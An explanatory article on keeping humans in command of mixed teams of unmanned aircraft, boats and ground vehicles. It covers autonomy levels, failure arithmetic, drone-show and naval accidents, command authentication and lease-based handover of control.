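# Fail-safe command of multiple unmanned vehicles at different levels of autonomy

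## What does it mean to command vehicles with different levels of autonomy?

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle that operates with nobody aboard. A person may steer it from a distance, supervise it while it carries out a task, or leave it to work alone for long stretches, and one team may include vehicles operating in all these ways. Commanding such a team means keeping a human in authority over every vehicle, whatever software is steering it. Fail-safe command means arranging that authority so that a broken radio, a software fault, a damaged vehicle or an exhausted operator leads to a tolerable outcome, and humans can take back control afterwards.

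Mixed teams already exist. In *Securing interoperable and integrated command and control of unmanned systems*, Smith and Biggs describe trials of MAPLE, a British naval research programme that runs many types of unmanned vehicle through one control system. A team of four worked with more than 20 vehicles, though some were in transit and needed little attention.

A smaller, invented team illustrates the terms. A wildfire is burning in hill forest and several hikers are missing. Two remotely piloted aircraft (A1 and A2) map the fire's edge. Six supervised drones (D1 to D6), which are small aircraft that can hover, search for the hikers. Four autonomous ground vehicles (G1 to G4) drive the forest tracks, check huts and carry water. Operators 1 and 2 each fly one aircraft, Operator 3 supervises all six drones, and nobody drives the ground vehicles. A commander directs the whole search.

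### Who commands and who controls

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) distinguishes command from control. A command entity is a human with authority over a vehicle, who can authorise someone or something to direct it and can withdraw or transfer that authorisation at any time. A control entity is the human or software that currently holds the authorisation. An operator is a human control entity.

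In the search team, the commander is the command entity for all 12 vehicles. Operator 1 is the control entity for A1, Operator 2 for A2, and Operator 3 for the six drones. Each ground vehicle's control entity is its own onboard software.

Software can therefore hold control of a vehicle but never command. The commander may leave G3 under its software's control all morning and then give it to Operator 3, and the design must give the software no way to prevent this. The US Department of Defense argues that this separation lets humans and machines work in one hierarchy while humans command at every level, and that the risk of a mishap rises if anything can usurp human command. The guide is inconsistent about who can authorise a control entity. Its introduction would let one control entity, including software, authorise another, while its glossary gives that power only to the command entity.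 The glossary's version seems safer to build on, because if software could authorise other software, a commander might no longer know what was directing a vehicle.

The department adds that a commander can use formal authority only with enough awareness of the situation and enough time to respond. For the search commander, that means learning that G3 is heading into a burning gully while a recall can still reach it. Shipping has a similar rule. Kasimatis explains in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that the International Maritime Organization's new code for autonomous ships requires a master who remains responsible for the ship and able to intervene, even from ashore.

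### Levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy describes how much of a given function a vehicle performs without human approval or action. The best-known scale comes from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It has ten levels:

1. The human does the whole job and leaves only the execution to the computer.
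2. The computer works out the options.
3. It also suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. It selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out.
5. It selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. It selects an action and gives the human notice in time to stop it.
7. It does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. It does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
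9. It does the whole job and reports only if its program determines that the human should know.
10. It also determines whether to do the job at all.

The steps between levels 5 and 7 matter most for safety. Engineers say a human is "in the loop" if an action waits for the human's approval, "on the loop" if it goes ahead unless the human stops it, and "out of the loop" if it goes ahead and nobody can approve or stop it. Roughly, the human is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop at levels 7 to 10.

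The match is loose, partly because actions differ in length. A level 7 function reports only after it has acted, but if the action takes ten minutes and the vehicle is visible on a screen, an operator can still interrupt it. Approval can also come at different times. The US Department of Defense counts a human as in the loop whether the approval comes in real time or in advance, as with a set of targets approved beforehand. By that reading, a commander who approves eight forest tracks for G1 at dawn is in the loop when G1 turns into the fifth, although nobody is watching. The timing of approval may matter little in normal operation, but it matters when the radio fails, because the vehicle still has an approval given at dawn but cannot receive one due at noon.

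A scale of human involvement also ranks some odd things highly. A washing machine completes its cycle without help, and few people would call it very autonomous. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used that example in 2007 to explain why its framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), has three axes:

- Mission complexity rises with tight deadlines, demands for precision, the amount of collaboration and gaps in knowledge.
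- Environmental complexity rises with rough terrain, bad weather, poor light, moving objects, radio interference and hazards such as fire.
- Human independence rises as people spend a smaller share of the mission intervening, plan less of it beforehand and give broader instructions, such as a whole mission in place of a route.

The score on each axis is a weighted average of several measurements. NIST judged that averaging the three scores into a single number would probably oversimplify. In the search team, for example, G2 needs equally little human help on a dry track at noon and on the same track in smoke at dusk. A single score would obscure the change in environment, which the commander has to know about. NIST also postulated that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the vehicle can do on any of the axes. This hypothesis is sensible, but the framework includes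 no data to support it.

In NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004), the difficulty of the mission and the surroundings helped to determine the autonomy level. In the 2008 edition, the level means only independence from humans, and the mission and surroundings provide context. The later definition is more useful for command because, under it, smoke drifting across a track changes the difficulty of G2's job without changing what G2 may do unasked. The 2008 edition also drops the linear scale, so a function at level 6 is not twice as autonomous as one at level 3.

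### Why a level belongs to a function

D4's level of autonomy depends on the task, so a single level for the whole vehicle would not be useful. D4 swerves around trees by itself, because no operator could approve each swerve in time. It flies its search pattern while Operator 3 watches. It needs Operator 3's approval to move to a different search area, since the move leaves a patch of forest unsearched and may put D4 in the way of another aircraft.

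Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) generalised this by dividing the work that automation can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, each of which can have its own degree of automation. For instance, Operator 1 flies A1 by hand while software picks out likely hot spots in the thermal image, so A1 is at the bottom of the scale for steering but much higher for analysis.

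Regulators and standards bodies have largely moved the same way. JARUS (2023), a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules for unmanned aircraft, assesses automation by function. The *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper* recommends describing automation by the specific system, task and context. ISO's final draft standard, *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)*, defines six levels, from 0 to 5, for flight control, which is only part of what a drone does. The new shipping code covers individual functions as well as whole ships, as Kasimatis notes, although IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* still applies "autonomous" to a ship. The US Department of Defense states that "No UxS is fully autonomous", where UxS stands for any unmanned system, but its glossary defines "fully autonomous" as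 a mode of operation. "Autonomous ground vehicle" is best taken as shorthand for a vehicle that performs most of its functions with the human out of the loop.

Some researchers would drop the scales altogether. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether levels of automation predict anything reliably or help anyone design a highly automated system. The MAPLE trials give this view a little support. Smith and Biggs found no statistically significant difference in overall performance between a realistic level of autonomy and a high one, in part because operators were more at ease with the lower one. A level is therefore a poor predictor of how well a team will do, but it is still useful as a record of who must approve what, which a designer can check function by function.

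The table below shows the record for the search team in normal operation. It uses Sheridan and Verplank's levels, and the commander is the command entity in every row.

| Vehicles | Control entity | Function | Level | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 (remotely piloted aircraft) | Operator 1 for A1, Operator 2 for A2 | Steering and height | 1 | In the loop: the operator flies |
| A1, A2 | As above | Adding a hot spot to the shared map | 5 | In the loop: the operator approves |
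| D1–D6 (supervised drones) | Operator 3 | Avoiding obstacles | 8 | Out of the loop |
| D1–D6 | Operator 3 | Flying the search pattern | 6 | On the loop: Operator 3 can stop it |
| D1–D6 | Operator 3 | Moving to a new search area | 5 | In the loop: Operator 3 approves |
| G1–G4 (autonomous ground vehicles) | Onboard software | Steering and avoiding obstacles | 8 | Out of the loop |
| G1–G4 | Onboard software | Choosing a route inside the assigned sector | 7 | Out of the loop |
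| G1–G4 | Onboard software | Leaving the assigned sector | 5 | In the loop: the commander approves |

A commander can be out of the loop and still be in command. For example, the commander does not approve G2's turns but can still recall G2 or hand it to an operator. A vehicle's level of autonomy can also change during a mission, and these changes need their own safeguards.

### States, modes and failure

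Engineers describe a vehicle's condition by its state and its mode. A state, as the US Department of Defense uses the word, is a condition in which a system can exist, seen from the design side. A system is in only one state at a time. A mode describes the condition from the operational side, such as transit, training, maintenance or carrying out the task. The state has to match the mode. For example, D4's rotors need to spin in search mode, but spinning rotors are a serious hazard in maintenance mode, when someone is reaching in to change the battery.

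A safe state is therefore one whose risk is acceptable in the present mode and surroundings. The guide's glossary defines it more strictly, as a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. No aircraft in flight could meet that definition, so a team that includes aircraft has to use the relative one. Under the relative definition, a state can stop being safe while the vehicle does nothing. G2, parked on a track with its brakes on, is safe at noon but in danger two hours later when the fire reaches the track, and a hovering drone is safe only as long as its battery lasts.

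A fail-safe vehicle enters a safe state when something fails, while a fail-operational vehicle keeps performing its essential functions. The nearest term to "fail-operational" in the 2008 NIST vocabulary is "fault tolerance", the ability to continue normal operation despite hardware or software faults. Fault tolerance is a stricter requirement, because a fail-operational vehicle may stop performing its non-essential functions.

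Whether a designer needs a fail-safe or a fail-operational vehicle depends largely on whether the vehicle can simply stop. An emergency stop cuts power to everything that moves. This is a reasonable fail-safe response for G1 if the track is clear of fire and of people trying to get out. NIST observes that an unmanned aircraft may be able to use an emergency stop only on the ground and needs specially designed procedures in the air. If A1's main flight computer fails at 300 metres, cutting power would not make the aircraft safe. A backup has to keep it flying until it has landed, so A1 must be fail-operational in order to end up fail-safe.

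### One dead radio, twelve vehicles

If the radio at the command post fails, every vehicle loses its link. A1 and A2 are in immediate danger because their steering is at level 1, so nobody is flying them. They can only follow a fallback that someone designed beforehand.

The drones still avoid trees. They can also keep flying their search patterns, but Operator 3 can no longer stop them. The team set this function at level 6, but it is now effectively at level 7 or higher, and no human authorised the change. The drones cannot move to a new area because the approval cannot get through.

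The ground vehicles behave much as they did a minute earlier, since their software was already choosing the routes. When the fire enters G3's sector, the vehicle can escape only by crossing the sector boundary. It stays in the fire because the rule that kept it under command requires the commander's approval to cross.

No single instruction works for all the vehicles when the radio link is lost. "Stop" suits a ground vehicle on a clear track but not an aircraft at 300 metres. "Carry on" suits the ground vehicles for a while but leaves A1 and A2 without a pilot. "Return to base" brings eight aircraft into the same airspace with nobody able to keep them apart. Until the link returns, the commander still has authority over all 12 vehicles but cannot exercise it. The designer therefore has to choose a response for each function, allow for surroundings that change after the link is lost, and load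 these responses before launch.

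## What can go wrong with many vehicles that would not with one?

A radio failure at the command post can cut off 12 vehicles as easily as one. Each vehicle can also fail by itself, as a lone drone can, by draining its battery or hitting a tree. Such failures are more likely in a larger team. For example, if each vehicle has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, the chance that at least one of 12 fails is about 11%. A team can also fail in ways that a lone vehicle cannot, because its members share equipment, airspace, information and people. Sorting these failures by mechanism is useful because a remedy for one may not work for another.

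| Mechanism | What happens | Example from the search team |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | One fault or event disables several vehicles together | Smoke blinds the cameras of all six drones |
| Cascade | One vehicle's failure brings about the next one's | G1 breaks down on a narrow track and traps G2 and G3 behind it |
| Conflicting orders | Orders that are sound separately are unsafe together | Operator 1 brings A1 down to 100 metres as Operator 3 sends D1 up to the same height |
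| Mistaken mode | Someone believes a vehicle is in a mode that it is not in | A volunteer reaches for D6's battery, thinking D6 is in maintenance mode like the drones beside it |
| Faulty or compromised member | Other vehicles or people act on bad information from one vehicle | G4 wrongly reports a track as clear, and G1 to G3 take it |
| Overloaded people | Vehicles need attention faster than people can give it | All six drones ask Operator 3 for a new search area in the same minute |

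The wreckage can look the same whether a shared cause brought down two vehicles or one vehicle's failure brought down the other in a cascade. The difference matters because wider spacing would stop a falling D2 from hitting D3 but would not help if smoke had blinded both.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

A common argument for using many vehicles is redundancy, since the others can carry on if one fails. If each of the 12 vehicles fails with probability 0.01 and the failures are independent, so that one failure does not make another more likely, then the probability that all 12 fail is 0.01^12, or 10^-24. Such a failure would almost certainly never happen.

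That figure depends entirely on independence. The beta-factor model drops the assumption by splitting each vehicle's failure probability, p, into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from a single event that disables every vehicle at once, and the rest comes from causes peculiar to each vehicle. For n vehicles:

P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]^n

If β is 0.1, the shared event has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and each vehicle's own causes have a probability of 0.009. The probability that all twelve vehicles fail from their own causes is 0.009^12, or about 3 × 10^-25, which is negligible beside 0.001. The whole team therefore fails about once in 1,000 missions, which is 10^21 times as often as it would if the vehicles failed independently.

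| Number of vehicles | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 12 | 10^-24 | 0.00100 |

The first spare vehicle provides nearly all the protection that spares can. Buying more cannot reduce the probability of failure below βp. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower that limit tenfold, but it requires finding what the vehicles share and making it separate for each vehicle.

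A search usually needs more than one surviving vehicle, so a fairer test of redundancy is whether enough vehicles are left. If the search can continue with four of the six drones, it fails when three or more are lost. The chance of that is about 1 in 51,000 if failures are independent, and about 1 in 1,000 if β is a tenth. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk by a factor of about 50, an error much smaller than 10^21 but one a commander is more likely to encounter.

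A maintenance record of 100 missions with no shared event is weak evidence that failures are independent. Either set of assumptions would produce about a dozen individual failures over that many missions, and even with β at a tenth, there is a 90% chance that the shared event would not have happened yet.

The value of a tenth is assumed for the example. The model is also crude, because it treats a shared event as hitting every vehicle or none. A gale could ground the search team's eight aircraft and leave the four ground vehicles working, while an error in the shared map could affect all 12. A designer needs a separate estimate for each cause and the vehicles it can affect. Mixing vehicle types helps only against causes that the types do not share.

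### Shared causes at three drone shows

Drone light shows are useful evidence because a crew flies hundreds of nearly identical aircraft from one ground station. The shows are simpler than a wildfire search because each drone follows a preloaded path.

Several drones crossed paths and collided during take-off at a show in Orlando in December 2024, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reports from the final findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The shared cause was a wrong centre point for the show, which the pilot had entered about 5 metres from the intended one. The software then assigned drones in the fleet of 500 to the wrong flight paths. A heading error of about 7 degrees also moved the show some 18 metres closer to the spectators, and the pilot's laptop held an outdated setting for the drones' virtual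 boundary. The accident did not require a fault in any drone, and spare drones using the same wrong settings would only have added traffic.

On 25 May 2026, 89 drones fell from a show of about 1,000 at Vivid Sydney, a festival of lights. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, note that the failure "has been blamed on radio interference". The operator, Skymagic, said in a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* that an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off made the drones' positions less accurate, and that some of them began automatic failsafe landings. The pilots ordered the fleet to stop in the air, assessed it and then sent the unaffected drones home. Skymagic thought foul play unlikely but had not ruled it out.

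No official finding yet confirms this account. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026) lists the accident under "Datalink" as well as collision with terrain, and expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026. The "Datalink" category suggests a lost or degraded connection, whereas Skymagic describes poor positioning. The two may be compatible, because drones flying in close formation often need radio corrections from a ground station. Satellite positioning alone can be metres out, so a radio fault could make their positions inaccurate even with good satellite reception. That this happened in Sydney is an inference, and it would not explain why only 89 drones came down.

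Landing immediately is a reasonable fallback for one drone over closed water, but when many vehicles take the same fallback together, a small chance that any one of them lands badly becomes a good chance that some will. Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* that six of the 89 drones made their failsafe landings on boardwalks and a bridge. Nobody was hurt, and Skymagic said that no drone had crossed the show's safety boundary, but a designer has to check the fallback for the whole fleet as well as for one vehicle.

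The best-documented case is in Melbourne, where a show lost 427 of its 500 drones on 14 July 2023. The ATSB's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, identifies wind as the shared cause. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. The crew measured 7 metres per second on the ground 13 minutes before launch, but the drones encountered winds of 18.5 as they moved out over the harbour. Up to 397 drones reported being out of position at the same time.

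The failures then cascaded as drones from the upper layers dropped into the lower ones and hit them. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so each depended on the others being in the right place at the right time. The US Department of Defense lists the unpredictable behaviour of "tightly coupled complex systems" among the safety challenges of autonomy. This formation was tightly coupled because one drone's error could affect its neighbour before anyone could act. However, collisions probably caused the smaller part of the loss. The ATSB found that most of the drones came down because their motors could not hold them up while countering the wind. Wider spacing would have prevented some collisions, but most of the fleet would still have fallen into the harbour.

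### Orders and modes on the water

Two accidents during US Navy tests in 2025 had more to do with orders and operating modes than with weather. On 23 June, a towboat was pulling an unmanned boat out of a Californian harbour when the unmanned boat accelerated and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that a preliminary investigation had found "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a machine was responsible (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

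Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) excerpts a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The boat was a GARC, a small craft made by BlackSea Technologies, running autonomy software from L3Harris. Its engine was in neutral, and its autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until the boat was well out to sea. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on that mode. Once the mode was on, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object.

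A boat on a tow line cannot stay 80 metres from the boat towing it, as the distance rule required. This conflict probably explains much of the GARC's behaviour as it sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side across the towboat's bow, although Manson writes that its final run back towards the capsized boat remains unexplained. The distance rule and the decision to tow were each sensible, but applying both at once was dangerous. The captain, who was nearest to the danger, could not take control.

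In response, engineers added a physical button so that a stray message could no longer release the boat, and they made each boat display its mode prominently. The display would have helped the captain only if he had had time to read it and somewhere to go. The button seems more valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first.

In July, an unmanned boat stalled during another test, and a second boat struck it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat hitting a wave, riding over the stalled boat's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course. It identifies the stalled boat as probably a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the moving boat as probably a GARC. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire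 training exercise* (2026) reports that the US military has since used Corsairs in combat and GARCs in a live-fire exercise.

The cause of the collision is less certain than the cause of the capsizing. A Reuters report carried by TRT World quotes an anonymous person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Manson's later account supports human error as a cause of the June capsizing, but the explanation for the July collision still rests on that one person. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and the report does not explain why the second boat failed to avoid a stationary one. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris after the collision, though the pause does not establish the cause. L3Harris stood behind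 its product.

The suspected weakness is still worth designing against because mixed teams often combine one supplier's vehicle with another's software. Suppose G2's route planner orders a halt and records the vehicle as stopped, but the message never reaches the driving computer. The commander's screen, which gets its data from the planner, shows G2 as stopped while it is still moving.

A mode display can mislead even when every message gets through. In Melbourne, the pilot ordered the fleet to "loiter", meaning to hold position, and the connected drones accepted the order. The screen correctly showed most of them in loiter mode, but the wind prevented them from holding position and they sank towards the water. An operator therefore needs to see how a vehicle's behaviour differs from its orders, such as how far D3 is from the point it is trying to hold.

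### When one member is wrong

A lone drone with a false position mainly endangers itself and whatever is beneath it. If D5 reports itself 40 metres west of where it is, the other drones may avoid the reported position and fly into D5. Operator 3 may also mark a strip of forest as searched when no drone has looked at it.

A vehicle can work properly and still follow the wrong plan because it missed an update. WFTV reports that when the Orlando crew adjusted the show's centre, the correction reached only 498 of the 500 drones, so the other two held different positions. It is unclear how much this mattered. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* mentions that the crew removed two drones from the show after a restart, and if these were the same two, they could not have hit anything. Other groups of vehicles face the same hazard. An update that reaches 11 of the 12 search vehicles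 may be more dangerous than one that reaches none, since 11 vehicles then act on a plan that the twelfth does not have.

Deliberate interference can look much like bad weather, because either can push vehicles out of formation. The ATSB told the two apart in Melbourne by using records from outside the drones. The positions on the pilot's screen matched the security-camera footage, so nobody was feeding the drones false positions. The ground station's recording also showed that every command and mode change it recorded came from the pilot or the drones' own programmed logic. A wildfire team has no security cameras over the forest, so it would need another way to check a member's reports independently, such as A1's view of the drones below it.

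### When everyone needs help at once

Average losses are a poor guide to staffing when failures have shared causes, because several vehicles can fail at once. By the earlier arithmetic, the search team loses an average of only 0.12 vehicles per mission, but its three operators could still be overloaded when failures happen together.

The Melbourne pilot was overloaded before the launch. A boat's mast stood in the drones' path, and moving the show to avoid it took 18 of the last 30 minutes. The ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the task would have needed about five. The copilot was out of practice, so the pilot was also dealing with the client and the support crew. Neither pilot nor copilot knew that the screen had a wind-speed readout, and the software gave no alert when the wind passed the limit.

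Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 showed errors, and within little more than two minutes over 400 did. The pilot's first order to hold position failed because the pilot had not selected any drones to receive it. A second order five seconds later succeeded. Up to ten drones reported autopilot failures, and the pilot had never before seen more than one at a time. The emergency procedure was to send the affected drone home and, if this did not work, to fly it back by hand, which the pilot could not practically do for ten drones.

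The Orlando pilot faced a similar problem and left the show running after losing control of 43 drones. According to FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the pilot told investigators that intervening could have created further hazards. The remaining drones finished the show and landed safely. That one outcome gives the decision some support, but it doesn't show that stopping them would have been worse. Skymagic's pilots stopped their fleet before assessing it. That worked in Sydney because most of the drones could still hold their positions, unlike the drones in Melbourne.

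After the accidents, the Melbourne and Orlando operators both decided to have two qualified pilots at every show. A second pilot can catch a wrong centre point or take over the telephone calls before launch. It is less clear that a second pilot helps during flight, because two people sharing 400 errors would still have 200 each to handle.

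## Who may give orders to a vehicle, and how is control handed over?

A second pilot also creates a hazard, because two people can give one vehicle conflicting orders. If Operator 2 sends D4 up to clear a ridge while Operator 3 sends it down to look at a hiker, D4 may do neither safely. The usual remedy is to have each vehicle obey valid commands from only one authorised control entity at a time. The 2021 guide from the US Department of Defense includes this rule under design safety precept 2 (DSP-2). One operator may direct many vehicles, and several people may be eligible to direct D4, but only one of them can control it at any moment.

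### Four checks on every command

Suppose D4 receives a command to climb to 120 metres. Its software should make four checks, in this order, before the drone moves:

| Check | How D4 makes it | Example of a command that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's identity | A digital signature shows which station sent the command and that nothing altered it on the way | A command from an unknown transmitter |
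| Current authority | D4 keeps a record of its present controller | A genuine command from Operator 1, who controls only A1 |
| Freshness | Each command carries the time and a number higher than the last one | An order to climb that arrives late, after a newer order to descend |
| Validity in the present mode | D4 holds a list of what it may do in each mode | An order to start the rotors in maintenance mode |

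The vehicle checks the sender's identity first because the next two checks rely on information in the message, such as its time stamp, which can't be trusted if anyone could have written it. A signature identifies the station but not the operator, so operators also need to log in.

DSP-2 covers identity, authority and mode. It defines a valid command as one that the vehicle is allowed or able to perform in its current mode, and it suggests giving every vehicle a unique identifier, so that an order meant for D4 does not move D5. DSP-2 does not mention the age of a command, but some robots already check it. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, a program that wants to command Spot, the company's four-legged robot, must first authenticate itself, then synchronise its clock with the robot's, and then acquire ownership of the robot.

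### What happens to a rejected command

Under DSP-2, a vehicle that receives an invalid command should recognise that it is invalid, not perform it, report it, and revert to a predefined action, such as entering a safe state or doing nothing.

One line of the precept has the vehicle fail safe after any invalid command, but a later line also permits it to do nothing. Doing nothing, in the sense of continuing with the last valid order, is usually better. If every bad command made a drone land, one faulty transmitter could bring down all six. Entering a safe state makes more sense when the rejected commands suggest that something is wrong with the vehicle's real controller, for example if Operator 3's own station starts sending commands with invalid signatures.

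The rejection report should go to both the sender and the vehicle's controller, and it should give the reason. When Spot rejects a command over ownership, its reply includes the cause and the current owner, according to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*. From such a reply, Operator 1 would learn that D4 belongs to Operator 3 and would not keep resending the order. Repeated rejections should produce one alert with a count, since Operator 3 may already have too many alerts to read.

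### A handover, step by step

Operational safety precept 12 (OSP-12) in the US guide covers the transfer of control. It mainly requires the controller handing over the vehicle to keep control until the receiving controller confirms that it has all the data needed to operate the vehicle. The guide's reasons for a transfer include workload, extending radio range and escaping a threat to the control station.

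Suppose Operator 3 is overloaded, and Operator 2 is free because A2 is on the ground refuelling. The commander authorises Operator 2 to take D6, and the handover goes as follows:

1. Operators 2 and 3 establish two-way contact.
2. Operator 3's station sends D6's position, height, battery charge, mode, current order, known faults and fallback.
3. Operator 2 checks the data and confirms that nothing is missing. Operator 3 is still in control.
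4. Operator 3 tells Operator 2 to take control.
5. Operator 2 takes control. D6 changes its record of its controller, reports the change to both operators and rejects any further commands from Operator 3.

OSP-12 provides the contact, confirmation and take-control messages. In addition, D6 keeps a record, which is useful because any of these messages can be lost.

If Operator 2's confirmation in step 3 is lost, Operator 3 keeps control and the handover is late. If the message in step 4 is lost, D6 may have no active controller, since Operator 3 has stopped watching it and Operator 2 is still waiting. The team could require Operator 3 to stay in control until Operator 2 reports having taken over, but if that report is lost, both operators think they control D6. Adding more confirmations only moves the problem to the last message. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem and have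 proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

Agreement between the operators matters less because D6 records who controls it. Both may think they are in control, but D6 obeys only the one in its record, and the other finds out when D6 rejects their next command. The record does not help when nobody is in control. In that case, D6 still lists Operator 3, who has turned to the other five drones, and it would refuse an order from anyone else. An operator's authority therefore has to expire.

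### Authority that expires

The idea of time-limited authority comes from computer networks. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) deals with workstations that keep local copies of files held on a central server. The server must not let anyone change a file while a workstation is relying on its copy, but it cannot wait forever for permission from a workstation that has crashed. The solution is a lease, which gives its holder specified rights for a limited period. During a lease of, say, ten seconds, the server needs the holder's approval to change the file. If the holder does not answer, because it has crashed or a message was lost, the server waits for the lease to end and then makes the change, so the failure causes a delay but not an error.

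A vehicle's controller can hold a lease in the same way and renew it every few seconds. Suppose the command post gives Operator 2 a 30-second lease on D6 at 14:00:00, and its link to Operator 2's station then fails. The command post cannot tell whether the station is dead or is still directing D6 over another link. The lease ends at 14:00:30, but the clocks may differ by up to one second. If Operator 2's clock is a second slow, the station will treat the lease as valid until the command post's clock reads 14:00:31. A replacement must therefore wait 31 seconds from the last renewal:

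wait = length of lease + greatest clock difference = 30 + 1 = 31 seconds

If Operator 2 releases control at 14:00:12, the replacement can start as soon as the release arrives.

Gray and Cheriton point out that two controllers can have authority at the same time if the issuer's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, since the issuer then ends the lease before the holder does. The opposite errors only waste time. The clocks need not show the same time if the issuer sends the lease as a duration ("30 seconds") instead of an expiry time, because then only their drift relative to each other during the lease matters. The holder should count the 30 seconds from when it requested the lease, because counting from when the reply arrived would let a slow radio link extend its authority.

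A command that Operator 2 sends in the last second of the lease might still reach D6 after the replacement has taken over. D6 needs to reject it, and can do so if every lease has a number and every command carries the number of the lease it was sent under.

Spot works in much this way, and the robot itself keeps the record of ownership. The newest lease has the highest number, and the robot rejects commands sent under an older one. An owner can let another program give commands through a sub-lease, or hold a lease on only the arm, the gripper or the legs. Programs that only read the robot's state or camera images don't need a lease. If the owner is out of contact for too long, its lease becomes "stale" and another program can claim the robot. An owner that resumes contact before this happens keeps control.

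If the lease is kept on the vehicle, the clock difference no longer matters, because only the vehicle's clock is used. A brief dropout also does little harm if nobody else wants control. This seems the better arrangement for D6. The command post still has to issue leases for things that no single vehicle can check, such as which operator may use the airspace between 80 and 120 metres.

### How long should a lease last?

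A short lease lets a replacement take over quickly but is more likely to expire while the controller is still working. Suppose each station renews its leases every five seconds and the radio loses one renewal in ten at random. A 10-second lease then expires after two lost renewals in a row, and a 30-second lease after six. The aircraft in the table flies at 25 metres per second.

| Lease | Wait for a replacement | Distance the aircraft flies in that time | False expiries from random losses | After a 40-second dropout |
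|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 11 s | 275 m | About 6 an hour | Lapses |
| 30 s | 31 s | 775 m | About 1 in 1,500 hours | Lapses |
| 60 s | 61 s | 1,525 m | Almost none | Survives |

Radio losses in hills tend to come together, because a ridge that blocks one renewal will probably block the next. A team therefore shouldn't plan for random losses, even though they make a 30-second lease look very safe. It would do better to record how long its dropouts last and choose a lease that outlasts most of them. Gray and Cheriton also used measurements to choose a lease length. On their system, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of what it was without leases, and longer leases saved little more. That figure reflects how often people at Stanford opened files, so only their method is a useful guide for vehicles.

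Every lease in the table is too long for A1, which cannot fly even 275 metres without being steered. The autopilot therefore has to take over within a second or two of losing the pilot's commands, long before the lease expires. The lease then only determines who may fly A1 next, so it can be long enough to last through a loss of signal behind a ridge.

### How a change of console shut off an engine

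A handover can cause an accident even when it leaves exactly one person in control. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains how a change of console led to the crash.

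The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console controlled the aircraft. On the controlling console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the other console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and was usually in the middle position.

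The pilot's console froze, so the pilot switched control to the camera console. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles first, which meant pushing the camera console's lever forward. The pilot, who later described being in a hurry, did not use the checklist. When control switched, the camera console's lever was still in its middle position, which commanded the fuel valve to close, and the engine stopped.

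The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The new console was probably not showing engine data, and the system used the same warning tone for every fault. Thinking that the second console had frozen too, the crew switched off the ground transmitter to trigger the aircraft's lost-link routine. *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, a copy of the investigators' report, states that this routine called for a climb to 15,000 feet, which was impossible without engine power. The aircraft, now on battery power, had shut down its satellite link to save electricity. It sank below the ground station's line of sight, and nobody could contact it again. The second console had been working all along, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis.

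The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room. The system's history suggests that another pilot could easily have made the same mistake. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, twice on the day of the flight. The pilot had not completed the training modules on handover, and had flown mostly an earlier model whose consoles had no lever that needed matching. In 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard had shut down in the same way after a change of position, but that crew restarted it.

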